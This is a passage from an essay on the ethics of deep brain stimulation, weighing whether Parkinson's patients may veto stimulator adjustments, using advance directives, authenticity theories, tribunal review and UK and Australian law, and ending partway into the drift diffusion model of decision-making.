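| Permitted change | "Return me to the last setting on which I was well, for 14 days. Limit my handset so that I cannot undo this. Do not switch the stimulator off." | The change is small, and she has lived with that setting before. |
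| Movement | "Raise the current again if I fall or cannot get out of bed alone. Do not simply increase my dopamine drugs." | Worse movement could injure her, and higher doses could make her impulsive. |
| Ending | "After 14 days I decide. I can cancel this at any appointment before the signs appear. Do not restrain or sedate me. It expires after a year unless I renew it." | She gives up one decision for a fortnight and sets a limit on force. |

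The signs resemble those that Lellis and colleagues list for mania caused by stimulation. Helen leaves out cheerfulness because she wants to be free to enjoy feeling better. The limit on force follows the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser's suggestion that people who write advance instructions should say when others must set them aside. Standing and Lawlor adopt this suggestion and also want frequent reviews and approval by a medical-legal body. Given the Dutch experience, a clinic might reasonably skip that approval for a two-week change.

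Three weeks after the recent increase in amplitude, Helen's daughter reports that Helen is sleeping five hours a night and talking much faster than usual. The psychiatrist confirms both signs. The neurologist offers to restore the old amplitude, and Helen refuses. If assessors find that she lacks capacity, her doctors could act in her best interests even without the document she wrote in advance, but it is good evidence of what she would want and of how far they should go. If she has capacity, English law lets her refuse despite what she wrote. Her neurologist can still show her the document and ask what has changed. Gergel and Owen think that some patients in the early stages of an episode might accept treatment just because they had written such a document. On Standing and Lawlor's view, the neurologist could go further and lower the current for 14 days.

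The same directive would have done little for the factory supervisor. His wife welcomed his good mood, so she would probably not have reported the early signs. He later refused to come to the clinic for an adjustment. His mania also outlasted the current by six weeks, so a 14-day reduction would have ended while he was still ill.

### Whether the earlier instruction deserves to win

Helen may not have been able to foresee what she was giving up, although she wrote her directive after an elated spell and so had some idea of both states. If stimulation can be a transformative experience, as Pugh suggests, the problem is worst for a directive signed before surgery. A patient at that stage can imagine reckless spending but perhaps not the relief that the supervisor felt when his depression lifted. A clinic could wait to take a directive until the patient has had an elated spell, even a brief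 one during programming. With the patient's agreement, it could also record the spell, as Coutinho and colleagues did with their elated patient, and play it back before the patient writes the directive. But a patient whose first spell was severe would have no directive in place when it began.

Helen might also have truly changed her mind. Standing and Lawlor address this possibility with a hypothetical patient, Jack. If Jack makes an appointment to cancel his contract and explains why, his doctors should believe him. If he first objects after the police have arrested him and a psychiatrist has arrived, they should be more doubtful. Standing and Lawlor draw on the philosopher Ryan Spellecy's idea that a genuine change of mind involves rationally reconsidering a plan, not just having a strong new desire.

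This test works better for a patient in crisis than for one who is mildly elated. Helen has plenty of energy and could easily book an appointment and explain herself fluently. Standing and Lawlor would not let her cancel the contract while she was spiralling, but their signs of spiralling include altered priorities and desires. A real change in what she cares about could therefore count as a symptom, and she would have no way to prove otherwise until the fortnight was over. That is tolerable if the wait is only a fortnight and she then decides freely. It would be much harder to accept if her doctors could renew the reduction whenever she asked for the old amplitude back.

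The hardest objection to applying this view to stimulator patients is that illness and treatment had already shaped the person who wrote the directive. P has long periods without symptoms, when he and the people who know him regard him as himself, but Parkinson's disease has no such periods. Some patients are depressed, and many take dopamine drugs that can affect their judgment. The supervisor was depressed before his operation. If he had written a directive then, he might have listed unusual cheerfulness as a danger sign and lost the mood he later valued. Writing the directive after surgery avoids some of these problems, but the patient is then writing under stimulation.

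Helen's doctors therefore cannot justify honouring her directive by saying that she wrote it free of the stimulator's influence. They have better reasons: she had months to think, she had experienced an elated spell and recovered from it, and she asked for a small change that she could reverse two weeks later. A directive that committed her to a permanently lower amplitude would need a much stronger justification.

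## The view that the choice must be one the patient recognises as their own

The stimulator may have influenced both Helen's directive and her present refusal, so her doctors cannot choose between them by asking which one it did not affect. Some philosophers would instead ask which decision is authentic, meaning that it fits who she is. On this view, doctors may discount a refusal that the patient would not recognise as their own, even if the patient has decisional capacity.

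Medical ethics does not usually impose this condition. Faden and Beauchamp, two leading writers on consent, argued that authenticity should not be a condition of autonomy in medicine. But White argues in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* that a patient's authentic values are an essential basis for judging autonomy and competence.

### Core self, endorsement and life story

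On the core-self version of the view, each person has a fairly fixed inner nature, and a choice is authentic if it expresses that nature. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, cite psychological research suggesting that most people think this way. It also found that people tend to see good qualities, especially moral ones, as part of the true self, which is a reason for caution about what relatives say. The Brisbane couples who blamed the stimulator for quarrels but saw new generosity as the real person returning may have been judging which changes were authentic by whether they liked them.

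On the endorsement version, a choice is authentic if the person reflects on the desire behind it and stands by that desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt requires wholehearted endorsement. David DeGrazia sets more detailed conditions for a project of shaping one's own life. The person must be honest, choose the project because they prefer it, and identify with that preference. That identification must not result mainly from influences they would find alienating on careful reflection.

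The narrative version treats identity as a life story that connects what someone has done, felt and valued. A choice is authentic if it makes sense as part of that story. Marya Schechtman's theory requires that people be able to explain why they act as they do and that their story fit the basic facts. Other people also help to tell the story. Baylis (2013), in *I Am Who I Am*, defends a relational account of this kind and denies that stimulation threatens identity merely by being a dramatic event, since people work such events into their stories all the time. When stimulation badly disrupts the story, Baylis would examine what has happened to the patient's agency.

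### Kraemer and Glannon on the same patient

Leentjens's patient was competent only with the stimulator off, and in that state he chose to be manic and able to move. Kraemer (2013) discusses this choice in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, using "autonomous" to mean mentally competent and treating authenticity as separate.

In an earlier article, *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), Kraemer described authenticity as a feeling that people express by saying "I feel like myself", and alienation as its opposite. Someone can feel like themselves while unhappy, or feel well while alienated. In published cases of Parkinson's patients, Kraemer found some who felt like themselves under stimulation and looked back on their untreated illness as a time of alienation. Others said the treatment had made them strangers to themselves.

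The Dutch patient may have belonged to the first group. If he felt like himself when manic and alienated when clear-headed and bedridden, no available setting would have let him be both competent and himself. Concern for his autonomy would favour switching the stimulator off, and concern for his authenticity would favour leaving it on. Any refusal he made while manic would come from the state in which he felt most like himself but reasoned worst.

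Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, explains the same choice without appealing to a feeling of authenticity. The man compared two bad outcomes, judged the loss of movement worse than mania, and accepted mania as a side effect. Glannon contrasts him with Freud, who had a painful oral cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end because he wanted to think clearly. Glannon is puzzled that an autonomous decision immediately took away the man's ability to reconsider it. The doctors therefore had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later, restore his competence and discuss the decision again. If the man competently declined these reviews in advance, the doctors would have to respect that.

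Glannon also considers whether mania might disrupt the man's life story so badly that a different person received the benefit. The man could probably still remember being unable to move and feel relief that he now could, and Glannon thinks this leaves enough continuity to say that he benefited.

Suppose the man, while manic, had objected when his doctors came to switch off his stimulator for a review. On Glannon's reading, they could go ahead unless he had competently declined reviews. If Kraemer's suggestion is right, they might still go ahead, but doing so would take him out of the only state in which he felt like himself.

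Wardrope, replying to Kraemer in the same journal, rejects the way Kraemer sets up the conflict. Wardrope argues that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, so cases in which a patient has one without the other show that doctors cannot respect autonomy by checking competence alone. Doctors would then have to consider authenticity when assessing every patient, but the argument does not settle what they should do when a patient has only one of the two.

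Richter makes a more basic criticism, that Kraemer infers too much about one patient. Nothing the patient is reported to have said shows that he felt authentic under stimulation. Kraemer wrote only that this was "at least a possibility", which is not enough to support an argument about what doctors owed him. He could not get out of bed without stimulation, so he had an obvious reason to want it back, whichever state felt like his own.

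Richter distinguishes three levels of autonomy, taken from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Operational autonomy is the freedom to choose means to a given end, which even a driver-assistance system has. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose and rank ends within a broader goal, as a self-driving car does when it picks a detour. Moral autonomy belongs only to persons, who can recognise a principle as their own reason for acting. Richter argues that a good person brainwashed into doing wrong still chooses means and ends, and so is autonomous on the first two levels, but that we would not hold them morally responsible. Richter thinks the same is true of a patient whose personality has changed severely.

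By this standard, Helen has operational and strategic autonomy when she plans her pottery studio. The levels do not show whether she has moral autonomy, since Richter also holds that nobody can infer a person's moral reasons from their words and actions. Richter concludes that if only a patient's personality has changed, removing the implant would be too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for this before treatment. But removal requires surgery, so this conclusion does not settle whether Helen's neurologist may lower the amplitude for a fortnight.

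### Seventeen patients on feeling like themselves

Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) provide some of the evidence from patients that Richter calls for. For *I Miss Being Me*, they interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease for about 45 minutes each, between one and six years after surgery. Four did not regard the disease as an intrusion on their lives, and none of those four felt estranged from themselves after the operation. Of the 13 who had felt alienated by their illness, eight described some estrangement afterwards, usually off and on. The other five gave accounts too unclear to classify.

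Gilbert and colleagues divide these experiences into two kinds. "Deteriorative" estrangement involves a loss of control. One woman became manic and impulsive and attempted suicide. She said she was "not the me that went into the surgery" and said of the implant, "I wish I could pull it out!" "Restorative" estrangement was more common. These patients felt they had recovered their strength or their old selves, but often overestimated what they could do. A 54-year-old woman who felt 15 years younger tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair.

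On a day when clinicians had turned up her stimulation, a third woman set out on foot for a place that would have taken her days to reach. She knew that she was not herself and that the adjustment was the cause, "so I knew it was fixable", she said. Her sense of strangeness warned her, and a patient like her has little reason to refuse a correction. The woman with the pool table had no such warning, because she felt strong and confident. The feeling of being oneself is therefore least useful in the patients whose refusals are most likely to be disputed.

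Whether a patient accepts the implant is no better a guide. Most of the 17 patients regarded it as part of their bodies. One man said "I charged myself up this morning", but he had also felt that he had lost his true self.

These are small numbers, and patients were recalling events from years earlier. Gilbert and colleagues did not interview relatives systematically, although one man who felt unchanged said that other people thought he had changed. They also warn that medication changes and disease progression may explain part of the estrangement. There are few other studies to check the results against. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of work, included 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and two contained quantitative data.

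Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have raised the same concern. In de Haan and colleagues' *Becoming more oneself?*, participants particularly wanted to know whether stimulation had made them more or less themselves. According to Pugh and colleagues' summary, some patients felt more themselves, while others reported specific behaviour that felt alien. De Haan and colleagues add that liking a change is not enough to make it authentic, because a person can come closer to their ideal self without becoming more themselves.

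### Helen and Daniel

Helen now says of her elation, "This is who I was before I got sensible." She has also used her savings to pay a deposit on the studio.

Daniel, another invented patient, is a 58-year-old former bus driver who has had Parkinson's disease for ten years. Two months ago his clinicians raised the amplitude of his stimulator. His hands became steady, he could cook and drive again, and his mood stayed even. But he felt as if he were watching somebody else live in his house. He used his handset to undo the increase. He has since fallen twice, and he will not let his neurologist restore the higher setting.

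His reaction is unusual but plausible. In *Alienation and authenticity in Parkinson's disease and its treatment*, Mosley, Hall and colleagues describe a growing recognition that a minority of patients have difficulties after surgery even though their movement improves. Gilbert and colleagues mention the "burden of normality", the trouble some people have adjusting to life without symptoms.

On the core-self version, either patient could be mistaken about who they are. Helen was careful with money for forty years, which suggests that the refusal is not her own, but she could answer that caution was only a habit her job required. Daniel's relatives may tell him that the man who can drive is the real one, and he could answer that ten years of illness made him someone else. No one can inspect a core self to settle these arguments. Relatives who believe the true self is good will probably decide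 that Helen's recklessness is foreign to her and that Daniel's recovery is genuine. They would then discount both vetoes, as they would if they had asked only which settings they themselves preferred.

The endorsement version initially supports both vetoes. Daniel recognises the refusal as his own, even though he does not recognise the man with steady hands as himself. He has thought about the falls and would rather risk them. Helen stands by her refusal too. DeGrazia's last condition might count against her if, on careful reflection, she would find the stimulator's influence alienating. At the present amplitude she says it set her free, but at a lower one she might say it had taken her over, and the condition does not specify the amplitude at which she should reflect.

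Pugh and colleagues distinguish inauthentic traits from inauthentic values. They describe a 70-year-old man whose stimulation gave him unwanted sexual urges he could not control. His values were intact, so he could judge whether better movement was worth the urges. By contrast, a patient whom stimulation has made apathetic may ask to continue because he no longer cares about being apathetic. They would give his preference much less weight, because the stimulation has altered the values he would use to judge it. Daniel resembles the man with the unwanted urges, since he can assess his strange new state from a settled point of view. Helen may be more like the apathetic patient.

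On the narrative version, Helen's refusal depends on whether her plans continue anything in her life. If she gave up pottery at twenty and always regretted it, the studio fits her story, though risking a third of her savings may not. Her daughter could confirm or correct her account. Daniel's story lacks an account of his recovery, and his family might help him develop one over several months. In a 2017 reply to Pugh and colleagues, Nyholm and O'Neill advise families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, because patients can feel alienated when others impose values on them. Daniel might change his mind after talking with his family, but that would not make his present refusal any less his own.

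### When stimulation produces the endorsement

Endorsement theories rely on reflection to reveal which desires are authentic. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, whose criticism Pugh and colleagues discuss, object that the reflection must then be authentic too, and that the theories provide no way to check this. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) give the example of a woman with anorexia who agrees to stimulation and endorses a different life depending on whether it is active. While it is on, she welcomes the change in her desires and asks for more. Once it has worn off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent.

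Nyholm and O'Neill argued that a person's authenticity can be judged at a single moment. They had in mind someone with long-standing obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose real self might be better served by breaking with the past than by continuing it. Pugh and colleagues reply that such a judgment can appeal only to the person's present values, which are the values in doubt.

Maslen and colleagues would instead consider how stable the patient's preferences are over time, both with and without stimulation, without calling either state the true self. This extends the comparison in Meier and D'Sa's cross-check over a longer period. Daniel does well by this standard, because he wanted the increase undone while it was running and still wants it undone. Helen has endorsed her elation for three weeks, at one amplitude.

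Helen's continued approval would prove little if the amplitude stayed the same. Pugh and colleagues accept that someone with chronic anorexia may come to hold its values authentically if she has built a coherent character around them over many years. By the same reasoning, Helen's elation might become her own after ten years. Her doctors would then feel bound to respect an endorsement they had helped create by leaving the amplitude alone.

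The other reply concerns how the change came about. Focquaert and Schermer, whom Maslen and colleagues largely follow, point out that a patient in talking therapy takes an active part in changing, whereas a patient receiving stimulation is passive and has no chance to accept or reject each change as it happens. *Losing Meaning*, a paper on narrative identity, notes that the changes can also be fast and far-reaching. Pugh and colleagues illustrate an authentic transformation with Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him by showing him that he will die alone and despised, a fate he already thought bad. People can replace any of their values in this way, but only by relying on other values that they keep.

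A change that stimulation causes directly can meet this standard too. If a woman agrees to stimulation because she wants to be rid of her anorexia, her new attitude to food makes sense given that wish. Helen agreed to stimulation to move better, and nobody gave her a reason to care less about her savings. Her indifference to money does not fit her earlier values the way the factory supervisor's relief from depression fits his.

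This reply is more useful than waiting, because a clinician can compare a new preference with what the patient cared about before the adjustment. Pugh and colleagues recommend asking patients why they want something and how it relates to their other beliefs, which may expose inconsistencies. The test is still imprecise, because most people have enough unfulfilled wishes to make a sudden change look understandable, and a talkative, elated patient may be very good at finding ones that fit.

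When a patient's values remain unstable, Nyholm and O'Neill suggest treating the state of mind whose values most people find reasonable as closer to the true self. This would count against Helen's refusal, and perhaps Daniel's. Pugh and colleagues object that authenticity matters because it is individual, so it is odd to measure it by what other people value. They warn that doctors could use the suggestion to disguise paternalism. If Helen's neurologist wants to lower the amplitude because she may lose her savings, that is a concern about her welfare, and calling her refusal inauthentic would hide this. The Mental Capacity Act contains no separate test of authenticity that would let her neurologist override her while she has capacity.

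## The view that someone independent must check the decision

On the fifth view, doctors should neither accept nor override a disputed refusal until someone other than the patient and the neurologist who wants the change has looked into it. This independent check matters most if patients tend to miss changes in themselves that other people can see. Helen, for example, may not have noticed how fast she now talks, though her daughter has. A few small studies offer some evidence on whether patients tend to miss such changes.

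### Whether relatives see what patients miss

For *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015), Pham, Solbakk and colleagues in Oslo gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before subthalamic surgery and again after three months of stimulation. They also asked some of the patients and their close relatives to rate the patients' impulsiveness. The 17 relatives who answered both times thought the patients now planned less before acting, while the 20 patients who rated themselves reported no change. Pham and colleagues suggest that patients may be less aware of such changes. But the patients' and relatives' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the scales, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for chance findings. The patients also described themselves as less persistent than before on another questionnaire, so they had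 noticed some change.

In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023) followed 48 patients in Tel Aviv for at least a year. Families' ratings of apathy and of executive function, which includes planning and self-control, worsened, but the change fell just short of statistical significance. All the patients and caregivers still said the declines in thinking, voice and speech were tolerable given the overall improvement. So a relative who notices a change may not want anyone to reverse it.

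*Triple perspective* (Mellace, Mameli and colleagues, 2025), a study in Milan, found more agreement. Patients, caregivers and neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how much each patient had improved six months after surgery. The average rating for psychological improvement was 6.4 from 25 patients, 6.1 from 21 caregivers and 5.9 from the neurologists, who rated 20 patients. Agreement about individual patients was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the group was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.90. Mellace and colleagues conclude that patients without major psychiatric or cognitive problems can report reliably on their own state.

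That is reassuring about most patients but less so about elated ones, because the researchers asked only about improvement. The factory supervisor and his wife would probably both have rated his mood highly in the months before his mania.

Interviews can reveal more than a mark on a rating scale. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, argue that standard personality questionnaires were not designed to detect the changes that stimulation can cause, citing Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2014), *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, among others. They add that reprogramming the stimulator may end a change before the patient is tested. They interviewed 11 Melbourne patients and their caregivers separately before surgery, and nine of these pairs again about nine months after it.

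Patients and caregivers mostly described the same kinds of change. But in three patient-caregiver pairs, the patient seemed to have limited insight, once during a brief episode linked to stimulation and twice because of cognitive decline. One caregiver went to appointments because her husband would otherwise have told the neurologist he was fine. She reported his impulsive behaviour, the neurologist adjusted the stimulation, and the behaviour soon stopped. Families were relieved when such episodes ended, but patients were not always pleased. One caregiver said the patient had felt great, and that losing the feeling was like being taken off medication.

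Some patients and caregivers agreed that something had changed but disagreed about why. In those cases, the patient was more likely than the caregiver to blame the stimulation. The interviews could not show which of them was right. A clinic therefore has good reason to ask a relative what has changed, but it should not assume the relative is right whenever their accounts differ.

### Who could do the checking

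Five kinds of checker are possible, and the people who know the patient best usually have the most at stake.

| Checker | What they know | What they may gain or lose | Power in England over a stimulator's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse or other relative | How the patient behaves at home, and how they behaved before | A calmer household or a livelier companion, and sometimes shared savings | None merely as a relative, but they can alert the clinic |
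| Treating team | The settings, the date of each change and its likely effects | Their reputation, and a patient who is easier to manage | Can reprogram the device with the patient's consent, or in the patient's best interests if capacity is lacking |
| Outside psychiatrist | The patient's mental state on one day, and whatever the records contain | Little, unless the clinic regularly provides them with work | Can advise on capacity |
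| Tribunal | Written reports and what people say at a hearing | Little directly, though members may fear blame for a bad outcome | None at present in a dispute like Helen's |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, including experts who disagree | Little directly | Can rule on capacity and, if the patient lacks it, on best interests |

Relatives may prefer a quieter person. Before surgery, some of the Melbourne caregivers worried that the patient might lose a defining quality, such as a "very placid" temperament. Afterwards, one said a formerly passive man had begun to disagree with people. A spouse could report this change as a symptom while the man himself sees it as recovery. *Caregiver Burden in Partners of Parkinsonian Patients with Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review, describes an early study in which some caregivers became hostile after the operation because they feared losing their new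 role. Other relatives prefer the patient elated, as the factory supervisor's wife did for a time.

Clinicians may defend their own treatment. A neurologist who has found a setting that lets a patient walk may be slow to accept that the same setting is making the patient reckless. One Melbourne caregiver said that when she and the patient mentioned changes in personality, staff tended to attribute them to Parkinson's and move on. The staff may have been right, since the disease does change people, but this explanation also spared them from questioning the device. Some patients and caregivers did not remember any clinician asking about mood or behaviour. Appointments were short, and one caregiver said medication and programming took up most of the time.

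An outside psychiatrist has less reason to favour either answer but also knows less. In an hour's meeting, Helen might come across as a lively retired teacher with an interesting plan. The psychiatrist would need her daughter's observations and the programming record to see that Helen's sleep, speech and spending all changed within three weeks of an adjustment to the stimulator. The psychiatrist can then weigh the daughter's and the neurologist's accounts without a stake in the result.

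### The tribunal hearing in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria has long required outside review of brain surgery for mental illness. According to Ian Freckelton's *Psychosurgery Review Board*, a specialist board decided these cases until July 2014 under a 1986 law that already counted electrodes in the brain as psychosurgery. The Mental Health Tribunal now decides these cases.

A psychiatrist can apply to the tribunal only if the patient has consented in writing. Victoria's Department of Health explains in *Neurosurgery for mental illness* that no parent, guardian or other substitute can consent instead. The tribunal must decide within 30 business days and must refuse unless it is satisfied that the consent is informed and that the surgery will benefit the person. To judge the benefit, it considers the likely effect on the illness, what would happen without surgery, the alternatives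 and the risks. It must also consider the patient's views about the alternatives and risks.

The Mental Health Tribunal's *Practice Note 2* (2023) also requires a report from an independent psychiatrist who is a leading expert on the disorder and has examined the patient in person. The doctor applying to the tribunal assesses the patient's capacity, and the tribunal will confirm it at the hearing, according to its patient consent form.

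Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, interviewed six people with severe depression who had been through this process, and five of their caregivers. Each patient had appeared before three tribunal members, with the clinical team and a support person if needed. Most found the hearing onerous and said it made them anxious. It also gave them a reason to prepare, and one patient said the panel "question you a lot so you have to be informed".

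Patients who were informed of the risks did not always care about them. After surgery, another patient recalled not listening to the warning about death and thinking, "I want to die anyway". A panel can miss such indifference, and so can an ordinary capacity assessment.

The Mental Health Tribunal's *2024–25 Annual Report* lists five applications for neurosurgery, all from one Melbourne hospital and all for deep brain stimulation to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The tribunal granted every one. Five cases are too few to show whether the hospital puts forward only suitable patients or the tribunal defers to the hospital's specialists.

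The tribunal can refuse surgery to a person who has capacity and wants it, if it doubts the benefit. This limits a competent choice, but does so by withholding a treatment. If a tribunal ordered a neurologist to lower the amplitude of Helen's stimulator, it would be imposing a change on her brain that she had refused, which would need a stronger justification.

Victoria's check also comes too early to resolve disputes over stimulator settings. In the depression trial, researchers tried five settings over five months after surgery and then began adjusting the stimulation for each patient. One adjustment left a patient talking to everyone and feeling "wired", which the patient found very frightening. The tribunal had given its approval before any of this happened. Before surgery, the participants also knew more about the dangers of the operation than about those of stimulation. After surgery,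 a psychiatrist must report the outcome to the state's Chief Psychiatrist within three months and again at 9 to 12 months. These reports could reveal a pattern of harm, but they do not give a patient or relative a hearing about a disputed setting.

Parkinson's patients do not go before the tribunal, because their surgery is not for mental illness. In their study of depression, Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement could stigmatise psychiatric patients, since cognitive impairment is also common in Parkinson's disease. They answer that stimulation for depression is still under investigation, so extra protection is reasonable until researchers know how well it works. This is a fair defence of a hearing before experimental surgery, but it would not justify checking later changes of setting only in psychiatric patients, because Parkinson's patients can also become manic under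 stimulation.

### The rules in Britain and the case for changing them

England and Wales have a similar check on psychiatric brain surgery, but it does not cover stimulators. Section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983 applies to operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning, and normally requires the patient's consent and the involvement of an independent doctor and two other people. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, has said that deep brain stimulation falls outside this section. In their 2019 article on the Act, Pugh and colleagues point out that doctors could therefore, in principle, lawfully implant a stimulator for a mental disorder without the patient's consent and, for the first three months of treatment, without independent approval.

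The Commission wanted to close this gap by adding stimulation to section 57. Pugh and colleagues object because of the Act's emergency rules, which let doctors treat a patient without consent or independent approval. Under these rules, doctors may give any treatment immediately necessary to save the patient's life. They may give a reversible treatment, even a hazardous one, to prevent a serious deterioration. If a treatment is both reversible and non-hazardous, they may also use it to relieve serious suffering or to stop the patient being violent or dangerous.

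Destructive surgery is irreversible and hazardous, so doctors could use it without consent only to save a life. Implanting a stimulator is hazardous too, but switching on one that a patient already has and has tolerated arguably is not. Under the Commission's plan, doctors might therefore lawfully use stimulation to control a violent patient without consent. Professional guidelines forbid using stimulation for "political, law enforcement or social purposes". The plan would also be inconsistent, because the Act does not allow doctors to override the safeguards on electroconvulsive therapy to control a violent patient. This argument is about switching stimulation on, but for the same reason, rules designed for an operation may give little protection once the device is in place.

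Pugh and colleagues recommend that doctors be able to bypass the safeguards on stimulation only to save life or prevent a serious deterioration. They also recommend that someone certify that the patient has capacity under the fuller test in the Mental Capacity Act. They suggest supporting this assessment with repeated conversations, before and during treatment, about what the patient understands and why they want to continue. Relatives, professionals and patient advocates could contribute. These conversations come closest to a check on later changes, because a clinician who had recorded Helen's reasons over four years could see how much they had shifted in three weeks. But the recommendations concern psychiatric treatment, so they would not cover her.

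Parliament has since passed the *Mental Health Act 2025*, which does not appear to have adopted either recommendation. Under its nearest provision, a new section 57A of the older Act, doctors will need a second opinion and a compelling reason before they give certain treatments for mental disorder to a patient who has capacity but has not consented. Mental health law can thus allow treatment against a competent patient's wishes, which the Mental Capacity Act does not, with an independent opinion as a safeguard. The new section is not yet in force. Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, a law firm's summary, says the first major phase of reform is due in 2027.

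Scotland extended its rules for psychiatric neurosurgery to brain stimulation. According to Pugh and colleagues, surgeons there may operate on a patient who lacks capacity only if the patient does not resist. A patient's resistance can therefore have legal force even when the patient cannot make the decision. However, the rule applies to surgery, and lowering a stimulator's current is much less intrusive.

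Australian states differ widely. Queensland bans destructive psychiatric surgery but allows stimulation if the patient consents and a tribunal approves. New South Wales bans both, except to treat listed conditions such as Parkinson's disease and tremor.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, calls for free and informed consent but does not bind governments. A general requirement of consent also does not settle whose decision should count when a device has influenced the patient's answer.

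### What a check on later changes would need

None of these arrangements gives Helen or her neurologist a quick independent decision about her stimulator's amplitude. A workable arrangement would need a record of what she was like before, a rule about when the check begins, a time limit and a way to appeal.

The clinic should make the record before any disagreement arises. Hurley (2024), in *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation*, proposes an exercise in which the patient and a caregiver each describe the patient's personality and identity before surgery. If the caregiver later sees a change, the patient can use these descriptions when deciding about treatment. For Helen, the clinic could add her usual hours of sleep, her spending habits and a short video, and update the record once a year. Without updates, it would show only what she was like while her Parkinson's disease was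 poorly controlled, and someone might mistake an ordinary recovery for a symptom.

A better trigger for the check than refusal alone would be a refusal combined with a marked change in sleep, speech, spending or temper soon after an adjustment. If every refusal brought an investigation, patients might agree to changes just to avoid one. Helen's case would trigger a check, but Daniel's would not, because his mood stayed even and he undid an increase because he felt like a stranger in his own house. His family could still ask his neurologist to talk to him about the falls. Using the same trigger for every patient with a stimulator would avoid singling out psychiatric patients.

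Thirty business days would be far too slow, because the factory supervisor became manic within about a week of an adjustment. Victoria's procedure for electroconvulsive therapy is a better model. In 2024–25 the Mental Health Tribunal decided 749 applications to give adults the therapy, all within five business days of receiving them. The tribunal refused 12%, most often because the patient had capacity. An order covers up to 12 treatments over no more than 26 weeks.

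Even if the check takes only five days, someone must decide which amplitude Helen should have while she waits. If it stays high, she may spend more of her savings, but if the neurologist lowers it, she undergoes the change before anyone has checked the decision. Because the law presumes that she has capacity, the neurologist should normally leave the amplitude unchanged until the check is done. Her daughter could meanwhile try to persuade her to put off any large payment. If the checker then finds that she lacks capacity and that a reduction is in her best interests, the reduction should end after a fixed period, such as a fortnight, unless someone makes a fresh case for continuing it.

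Victorians can ask a second tribunal to review the first tribunal's decision, and they made 44 such applications in 2024–25. But an appeal is hard to design here, because lowering Helen's amplitude might also take away her wish to appeal. Nobody could then tell whether she had accepted the decision on reflection or the lower current had changed her mind. Before the reduction, she could therefore choose someone to argue for the view she holds now. Her daughter should also be able to appeal if the checker leaves the amplitude high.

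The checker would still need a question to answer, most obviously whether Helen has capacity. Two Mental Health Tribunal cases about electroconvulsive therapy suggest how a panel might approach it. A woman known as OXQ refused the therapy. She described it accurately and mentioned memory loss after earlier treatment, but she also believed that her doctors were acting out of jealousy and were already giving her the therapy. The tribunal found that her delusions prevented her from weighing the information. A man known as MFG had recently been severely manic and hoped the therapy would help him start a new life, including launching a business. His doctors thought he lacked capacity, but the tribunal found that he could use and weigh what they had told him.

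OXQ resembles the factory supervisor once he believed that his clinicians were conspiring against him. An independent panel could have examined that belief if he had agreed to attend. Helen is more like MFG, because she has an ambitious plan and no delusions, but MFG wanted the treatment his doctors recommended and Helen is refusing hers. A checker who looked only at capacity might well find that she can decide for herself, which would leave her neurologist with no more power to lower the amplitude than before. To give the neurologist that power, the law would have to let the checker override a competent refusal on specified grounds, such as an earlier directive or a sudden change in what she values.

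## Does subthalamic stimulation impair the judgment a veto needs?

In the clinical cases, stimulation altered patients' judgment by raising their mood, but most patients never become manic. Laboratory researchers have looked for a subtler effect in patients whose mood is steady. They suspect that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus makes people decide too early. If so, a patient might refuse a new setting before thinking it through.

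### How the nucleus delays action

Areas at the front of the brain become active when two possible actions compete. Some of their nerve fibres run straight to the subthalamic nucleus, forming the hyperdirect pathway. The nucleus then makes the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, hold movement back more strongly. The person pauses briefly and can take in more information. Jahanshahi (2013), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, describes recordings from monkeys that had to override a habit. Neurons in the frontal cortex fired first, followed by neurons in the nucleus, and then the animal responded.

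People can hold back in at least two ways. They can cancel a movement already under way, as a pedestrian does when a car suddenly appears, or restrain themselves in advance, as a pedestrian does by slowing down before a busy road. These abilities seem to depend on partly different fibres, so stimulation might weaken one and spare the other.

In their 2024 review, Herz and colleagues say the effects of stimulation are consistent with the cortex having a weaker influence on the subthalamic nucleus. A patient with the stimulator on should therefore pause less when options conflict.

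### The drift diffusion model

To test this idea, researchers need to separate a hasty decision from a fast movement. Most use the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence.

Suppose a person is choosing between A, which the evidence favours, and B. A running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards A at an average rate *v*, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches +*a* and B if it reaches −*a*. The distance *a* is the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person gathers before committing to an option. If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, then:

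- the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2*va*));
- the mean decision time is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*).

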